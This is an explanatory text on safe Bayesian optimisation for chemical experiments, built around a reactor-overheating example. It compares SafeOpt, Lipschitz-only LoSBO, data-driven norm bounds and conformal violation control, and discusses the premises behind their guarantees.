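Safe Bayesian optimisation permits a condition only if the measurements and stated assumptions together imply that it is within the limit, whereas a learned constraint permits any condition where its surrogate does not predict a violation. The search starts from conditions known to be safe, which in the running example are the two runs at 60 and 80 °C, and expands the permitted region step by step.

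### How SafeOpt chooses an experiment

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. The original version uses one quantity as both the objective and the safety measure, such as a patient's comfort during treatment, which must not fall below a threshold. Later versions model the safety constraint separately, as a reactor requires. The steps below follow *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), with a separate constraint and the signs changed for an upper limit.

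1. **Calculate bounds.** For the yield $f$ and the overheating $g$, the lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ are the posterior mean minus and plus $\beta$ standard deviations. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, the method keeps it.

2. **Update the safe set.** Let $L$ be the most that overheating can change per degree. A condition $x'$ joins the safe set $S$ if some condition $x$ already in the set satisfies
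$$u_g(x) + L\,|x - x'| \le g_{\max}.$$

3. **Find the candidates that may improve the objective.** These are the safe conditions whose upper bound on yield is at least as high as the best lower bound on yield in the safe set.

4. **Find the candidates that may enlarge the safe set.** These are the safe conditions where a favourable measurement, equal to the lower bound $l_g(x)$, would certify at least one new condition.

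5. **Run the most uncertain candidate** from steps 3 and 4 together.

Suppose a chemist knows that overheating changes by at most 1.5 K per °C. The run at 80 °C overheated by 10 K, which leaves a margin of 15 K, so every temperature up to 90 °C is safe. The run at 60 °C has a margin of 21 K and extends the safe set down to 46 °C. With a lengthscale of 20 °C and a multiplier of 2, the candidates that might beat the 60% yield lie between 77 and 90 °C. Those that might enlarge the safe set lie in two ranges, 46 to 60 °C and 80 to 90 °C.

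The yield is most uncertain at 46 °C, with a standard deviation of 8 points compared with 6 at 90 °C. SafeOpt therefore selects 46 °C for the next run, although the surrogate predicts a yield of only 36% there. The run is harmless, but it can only certify colder temperatures, which the laboratory has little reason to use. A later method, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), avoids many such runs by enlarging the safe set only towards conditions that look promising.

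### The guarantee and its premises

SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every run in the campaign stays within the limit. The probability applies to the whole campaign, so the risk does not add up from run to run. The guarantee has four premises:

- The starting conditions are safe.
- The slope bound $L$ is correct.
- The measurement noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation $R$.
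- The constraint belongs to the family of functions that the kernel defines, and its norm in that family is at most a known number $B$.

The last premise needs some explanation. A kernel defines a family of curves, which one can build by adding up kernel-shaped bumps of different heights $a_i$ centred at different points $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x, x_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i, x_j).$$

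The family, which also includes the limits of such sums, is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and $\|f\|$ is the RKHS norm. A low, gently varying curve has a small norm, and a tall curve has a large one. A curve that changes sharply within a lengthscale also has a large norm, because building it takes large bumps of opposite sign close together.

The norm enters the guarantee through the multiplier on the standard deviation. A valid choice, which goes back to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, is

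$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $K_t$ is the table of kernel values between the runs so far and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the surrogate assumes. The first term covers how far the true curve can stray from the surrogate's prediction, and the second covers noise. If $R = \sqrt{\lambda}$ and $\delta$ is 1%, the second term is at least 3.0. The multiplier of 2 that most users choose is then too small even before they add the norm.

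The running example has no noise, so the multiplier equals $B$. The earlier constraint surrogate has a prior mean of 7 K, a signal standard deviation of 5 K and a lengthscale of 20 °C. A curve through the two measurements can have a norm as small as 1.4, but the true overheating function has a much larger one. A function can deviate from the prior mean by at most its norm times the signal standard deviation, and the true overheating at 140 °C is 149 K above the prior mean, so its norm must be at least about 30.

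Some popular versions of SafeOpt drop the slope bound and certify any condition where $\mu_g + \beta\sigma_g$ is within the limit. With $\beta = 2$, this sum never exceeds 18.5 K, so they would certify the whole design space, including 140 °C. If $\beta$ were raised to 30, they would certify only temperatures less than 3 °C beyond the run at 80 °C.

Strictly speaking, no finite norm is valid here, because every function in the squared-exponential kernel's family stays bounded when continued beyond the design space, whereas an exponential grows without limit. A Matérn kernel would give a finite norm, but calculating it would require knowing the whole curve in advance.

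### What happens with the customary multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that used a valid multiplier. Users typically set it to 2, 3 or 4. To test whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 noisy measurements taken between 0 and 1, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel. They then checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the posterior mean over the whole interval.

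On average, the bounds failed somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation was 3,882, so large that the bounds must have failed nearly always for some functions and rarely for others.

A broken bound leads to an unsafe run only if the optimiser chooses a point where the bound fails, so they also ran 10,000 complete searches on each of 100 functions, with 20 experiments per search. The last column of the table is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the search achieved.

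| Method | Searches that never started | Searches with a violation, average | Same, worst function | Performance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Slope bound only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

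With the customary multiplier, 2,862 of 10,000 searches on the worst function made an unsafe query. The average of about 4% better represents a typical problem, but a laboratory cannot tell beforehand whether its reaction resembles the worst function. With a valid multiplier and the true norm, no search broke the limit, but nearly a third could not take a first step because the bounds were too wide to certify any new query as safe.

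The true norm was available only because the functions were artificial. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that connects it to knowledge an engineer might have. Some express it through the function's values at many points, but calculations from a finite number of points give lower bounds, and safety requires an upper bound. Others describe it as a kind of energy that is higher when the function oscillates rapidly, which helps intuition but doesn't provide a numerical value for the norm.

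Guessing high doesn't solve the problem either, as the table shows for a norm of 20, and nobody knows what a cautious guess would be. The number can't be found by trial and error, because the method must prevent even the first unsafe trial. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can ensure SafeOpt is safe in practice as long as its safety depends on this number.

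### Certifying with a slope bound alone

Their alternative is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). A function is Lipschitz continuous if its slope never exceeds some constant $L$. LoSBO needs this constant and a bound $E$ on the measurement error, and it leaves the surrogate out of the certificate. After a run at $x_t$ with a measured overheating of $y_t$, it certifies every condition $x$ for which

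$$y_t + E + L\,|x - x_t| \le g_{\max}.$$

The true overheating at $x_t$ is at most $y_t + E$, and moving from $x_t$ to $x$ can add at most $L$ times the distance between them. So if both bounds are right, every run is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

LoSBO still uses the surrogate to choose among the certified conditions, but a bad lengthscale can now only slow the search down. The laboratory can refit the kernel and change the multiplier at any time. However, LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof of convergence. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore some unusual functions properly, although they did not encounter one in their experiments.

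LoSBO had the best performance in the table and no violations. However, it was given a correct slope, calculated by adding 10% to the steepest slope of the true function. The results show that the method works when the slope is correct, but not how often a laboratory would get it wrong.

If the thermometer can be off by up to 1 K, the first step from 80 °C shrinks from 10 to 9.3 °C. A run whose true overheating is just under 25 K could still give a reading above 25 K and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Doubling the error bound $E$ in the formula prevents such false alarms and shortens the step to 8.7 °C.

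### Where the slope comes from

In the running example, the safety of the next run depends entirely on the number the chemist enters for $L$.

| Slope bound | Valid range | Highest temperature certified from 80 °C | True overheating there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 K per °C, estimated from the two runs | not a valid bound above 80 °C | 130 °C | 99 K |
| 1.5 K per °C | up to about 105 °C | 90 °C | 16 K |
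| 7.2 K per °C | up to 140 °C | 82 °C | 11 K |

The estimate in the first row matches the 6 K rise in overheating over 20 °C, but that rise was measured under mild conditions. The slope increases with temperature, so an estimate from these data will be too low at higher temperatures. A related problem is that the runs needed for a good estimate must themselves be safe, which is why Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating the slope during the search.

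With the bound of 1.5 K per °C, a run at 90 °C that overheats by 16 K certifies temperatures up to about 96 °C. A run at 96 °C then certifies temperatures up to about 99 °C. The steps keep shrinking and never pass the true limit of 100 °C.

A bound that holds up to 140 °C has to allow for the steepest part of the curve, which the search will never reach. This bound permits steps of only about 2 °C, so the laboratory needs five intermediate runs before it can reach 90 °C. Capping the design space at 105 °C makes the smaller bound sufficient, so a hard limit from calorimetry also speeds up the certified search.

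Bounding the growth factor instead of the slope also lengthens the steps, and amounts to using LoSBO on the logarithm of the overheating. Suppose a chemist can show that overheating grows by at most a factor of 1.8 per 10 °C anywhere up to 140 °C, when the true factor is 1.6. The run at 80 °C then certifies temperatures up to 95 °C, where the mixture overheats by 20 K. The chemist must justify the factor with a heat balance or tests, because overheating grows much faster than the reaction rate close to a runaway.

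It also helps to know whether heating or cooling increases the hazard. The symmetrical slope bound initially certifies nothing below 46 °C, although a run at 40 °C would overheat by only 1.6 K. If overheating never increases when the mixture is colder, certifying one temperature also certifies every lower one. This assumption holds for the batch in the example but not for a process with a slow feed, where unreacted material accumulates in a cold mixture.

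None of these bounds holds if the chemistry changes unexpectedly. If a decomposition began at 93 °C and added 5 K for each degree above that, the certified run at 96 °C would overheat by about 36 K. The slope must therefore come from calorimetry, reaction kinetics or a trustworthy simulation that covers every temperature that could be certified.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) regard the slope as no easier to know than the norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, they keep the norm and estimate an upper bound on it from the data in every round. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, each a sum of kernel-shaped bumps with random positions and heights, and calculate their norms. They discard the largest norms, just under 80 with their settings, and use the largest remaining norm as the bound.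 A neural network can raise this bound as an extra precaution, but the guarantee does not depend on the network.

The theory behind the choice treats the norm of the real function as one more random draw from the same distribution. If that is true, then with 99% confidence, the bound has at least a 90% chance of exceeding the real norm. The resulting bounds have a 99% chance of holding, so the probability that every run in the campaign is safe is at least 89%. That guarantee would be too weak for a reactor because it allows up to an 11% chance of a violation during the campaign, but stricter settings are possible.

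Tokmak and colleagues openly discuss the method's weak point, its assumption that the real reaction resembles the randomly generated functions. A reaction with a sharp runaway may be quite unlike any of the 1,000 random curves that fit a few mild runs. When the team tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, it fell below the true norm in only two cases, well within the guaranteed range, but they had built those functions in much the same way as the random ones.

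The approach also worked on hardware when Tokmak and colleagues used it to tune two parameters of a controller that balances an inverted pendulum. All 30 experiments were safe. In six simulated control tasks, their method improved performance without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt frequently broke the limit on these tasks when its assumed norm was small, and when the norm was large it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

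Part of the improvement came from estimating separate norms in small cubes around the tested conditions. A system often behaves smoothly where it is safe and changes abruptly where it is not, so a norm that covers the whole design space can be needlessly large. In the example reaction, the overheating curve is much gentler below 100 °C than above. A local norm allows longer steps, but the random functions in each cube must again be representative of the real function.

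### Several limits and a test on a car

Most plants have more than one limit, such as a reactor's maximum temperature and pressure. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints by giving each its own bounds on slope and error. A condition counts as safe only if the measurements certify it for every constraint.

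They used the method to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path. To check for dangerous oscillation, the software also simulated a sudden sideways error of 1 m on a straight, after which the car had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second. The slope bounds came from expert knowledge and earlier simulations.

| Experiment | Parameters | Iterations | Violations | Improvement over its starting point |
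|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 15 | 0 | 70% |
| Second | 3 | 13 | 0 | about 28% |

These results show that engineers can find usable slope bounds for a real machine, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of a violation. If every run had a 10% chance of breaking a limit, 28 clean runs in a row would occur about 5% of the time. In the simulations that preceded the road test, the version of SafeOpt for several constraints had no violations either, so the study does not show that slope bounds are safer.

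In the road test, communication errors between the car and the optimiser also produced some false measurements, which Menn and colleagues could correct only afterwards from the logs. A certificate calculated from a false reading is worthless unless the error stays within $E$, so it was partly luck that those runs stayed safe, although Menn and colleagues take the outcome as a sign that the method is robust. False readings are a risk in any laboratory, and in a reactor a second, independent temperature sensor would be a cheap protection against them.

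The car kept driving while the optimiser calculated, so the optimiser had to choose the next parameters before the latest results were available. Menn and colleagues certified those parameters using only completed measurements. A laboratory that runs several reactors in parallel needs the same rule, because a prediction for an unfinished run cannot support a certificate.

### Holding the violation rate to a chosen level

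The methods so far guarantee no violations, but only if an assumption about the constraint holds. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes a method that allows some violations so that it needs no such assumption. It guarantees that at most a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the runs will break the limit.

Conformal prediction is a family of techniques that adjust a model's stated uncertainty according to the errors it has made. Here the optimiser keeps a tally $A$, which it updates after each run:

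$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha').$$

The term $e_t$ is 1 if the run broke the limit and 0 if it did not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The next multiplier for the safety bounds is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + A_{t+1}}{2}\right),$$

with negative tallies counted as zero. A tally of zero gives a multiplier of 0, and a tally of 0.95 gives about 2. Once the tally reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite, and the optimiser may run only the starting conditions known to be safe. Violations therefore stop until enough safe runs have lowered the tally again. For a campaign of $T$ runs, the guarantee follows from setting

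$$\alpha' = \frac{T\alpha - 1 - (1 - A_1)/\eta}{T-1}.$$

The guarantee limits the number of violations but not their severity. Suppose the laboratory in the running example plans 20 runs, tolerates a violation rate of 10%, sets $\eta$ to 2 and starts the tally at zero. The first multiplier is then 0, so the optimiser may run any temperature where the predicted overheating is below 25 K. The prior mean is 7 K, so this allows the whole design space. The optimiser would choose the most uncertain candidate, 140 °C, where the mixture overheats by 156 K. If the vessel survived, the tally would rise to 1.95, and the optimiser would spend the other 19 runs on the starting conditions. The final violation rate would be 5%, which satisfies the guarantee.

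When measurements are noisy, the method counts a run as a violation if the reading comes within a safety margin of the limit. It also needs a bound on how often large errors occur, which the laboratory can estimate from repeated measurements. The guarantee becomes probabilistic, because an error larger than the margin can still hide a violation.

In a test with a deliberately wrong kernel and a tolerated violation rate of 30%, the conformal method stayed below that rate throughout. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations at all, exceeded it for a considerable part of the search. The conformal method also reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

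Zhang and colleagues then simulated a flow reactor in which the optimiser chose a temperature between 140 and 200 °C and a pH of up to 1 to maximise the yield over 50 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the selectivity was lower than the yield. The conformal method met its guarantee at every noise level they tried. SafeOpt, with an assumed norm of 3, met the target only when the noise was large, because noise raises its multiplier and makes it more cautious. The limit in this test concerned product quality rather than a physical hazard. The conformal method suits such limits, because a failure wastes only a sample or an afternoon and a laboratory can sensibly say how many failures it will accept.

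### Safe methods on a simulated plant

*Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and del Rio Chanona, 2025) adapts four methods to the Williams–Otto reactor, the simulated plant on which Krishnamoorthy tested ECCBO. The methods are SafeOpt, GoOSE, a GP method with trust regions, and StableOpt, which looks for settings that perform well even under the worst disturbance. The paper compares their speed, handling of unknown constraints, practicality and robustness to disturbances, and finds different strengths and limitations in each.

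Two of the limitations are obstacles in most plants. SafeOpt and GoOSE divide the design space into a grid, which suits continuous settings poorly. In their standard form, SafeOpt, GoOSE and StableOpt can handle only one safety constraint, but the Williams–Otto problem described earlier has two. Lee and del Rio Chanona list neither problem for the trust-region method, but a trust region does not certify that any individual run is safe.

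The grid becomes unmanageable as inputs are added. With 100 values per input, three inputs give a million grid points and six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt and LoSBO impractical beyond about three inputs for this reason. They therefore propose a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that does without a grid. Each run certifies a ball around itself with a radius of

$$r_t = \frac{g_{\max} - y_t - E}{L},$$

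and the optimiser looks for the highest upper confidence bound inside each ball with an ordinary numerical search. It has no separate rule for enlarging the safe set. In the running example, with a slope bound of 1.5 K per °C, it would go straight to 90 °C instead of spending a run at 46 °C.

Removing the grid saves computing time but does not enlarge the certified region. A ball with a radius of one tenth of each input's range covers 20% of a design space with one input, 0.4% with three inputs and 0.0005% with six. A campaign with six inputs could therefore use up its budget before the safe set reached a distant optimum. Giving each input its own slope helps, because with one shared slope the most dangerous input restricts the steps in all the others, even those that hardly affect the hazard.

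### Safe conditions that the search cannot certify

All of these certificates extend outwards from tested conditions, so an unsafe region can block the way to a safe one. If a reaction were safe below 100 °C and again above 130 °C, a search that started at 60 °C would never reach the upper range, even if the best yield were there. SafeOpt's guarantee therefore covers only the best condition it can reach through safe steps. A choice between solvents causes the same problem if nobody knows how much the overheating changes from one solvent to another. In these cases the laboratory needs a separate safe starting condition for each region or solvent, which a calorimeter test could provide.

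GoSafe, a method from robotics, lets a robot test settings outside the certified region because a backup controller takes over when a trial approaches a limit. In a reactor, a quench system could serve as the backup, but only if it stopped the reaction in time under every condition the optimiser might try.

Certification can also stall at the edge of the tested region, where the surrogate has runs on only one side. The constraint surrogate used above gives the overheating a standard deviation of 0.9 K at 70 °C and 1.9 K at 90 °C. With a multiplier of 10 on the standard deviation, the upper bound is 16 K at 70 °C and 31 K at 90 °C. A method that certifies from these bounds would accept 70 °C and reject 90 °C, although the true overheating at 90 °C is only 16 K.

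The extra uncertainty at faces and corners, which draws an ordinary optimiser outwards, therefore holds a safe one back exactly where the safe set has to grow. The weights that Bånkestad and Sjölund use to reduce this uncertainty are acceptable in the score that ranks the candidates, but in a safety bound they would shrink the stated uncertainty without any new measurement to justify it. A slope bound avoids the problem because its certificate depends only on the reading and the distance. Otherwise, the laboratory can take a shorter step. A run at 83 °C passes the same test with the multiplier of 10, and its result lowers the uncertainty at 90 °C.
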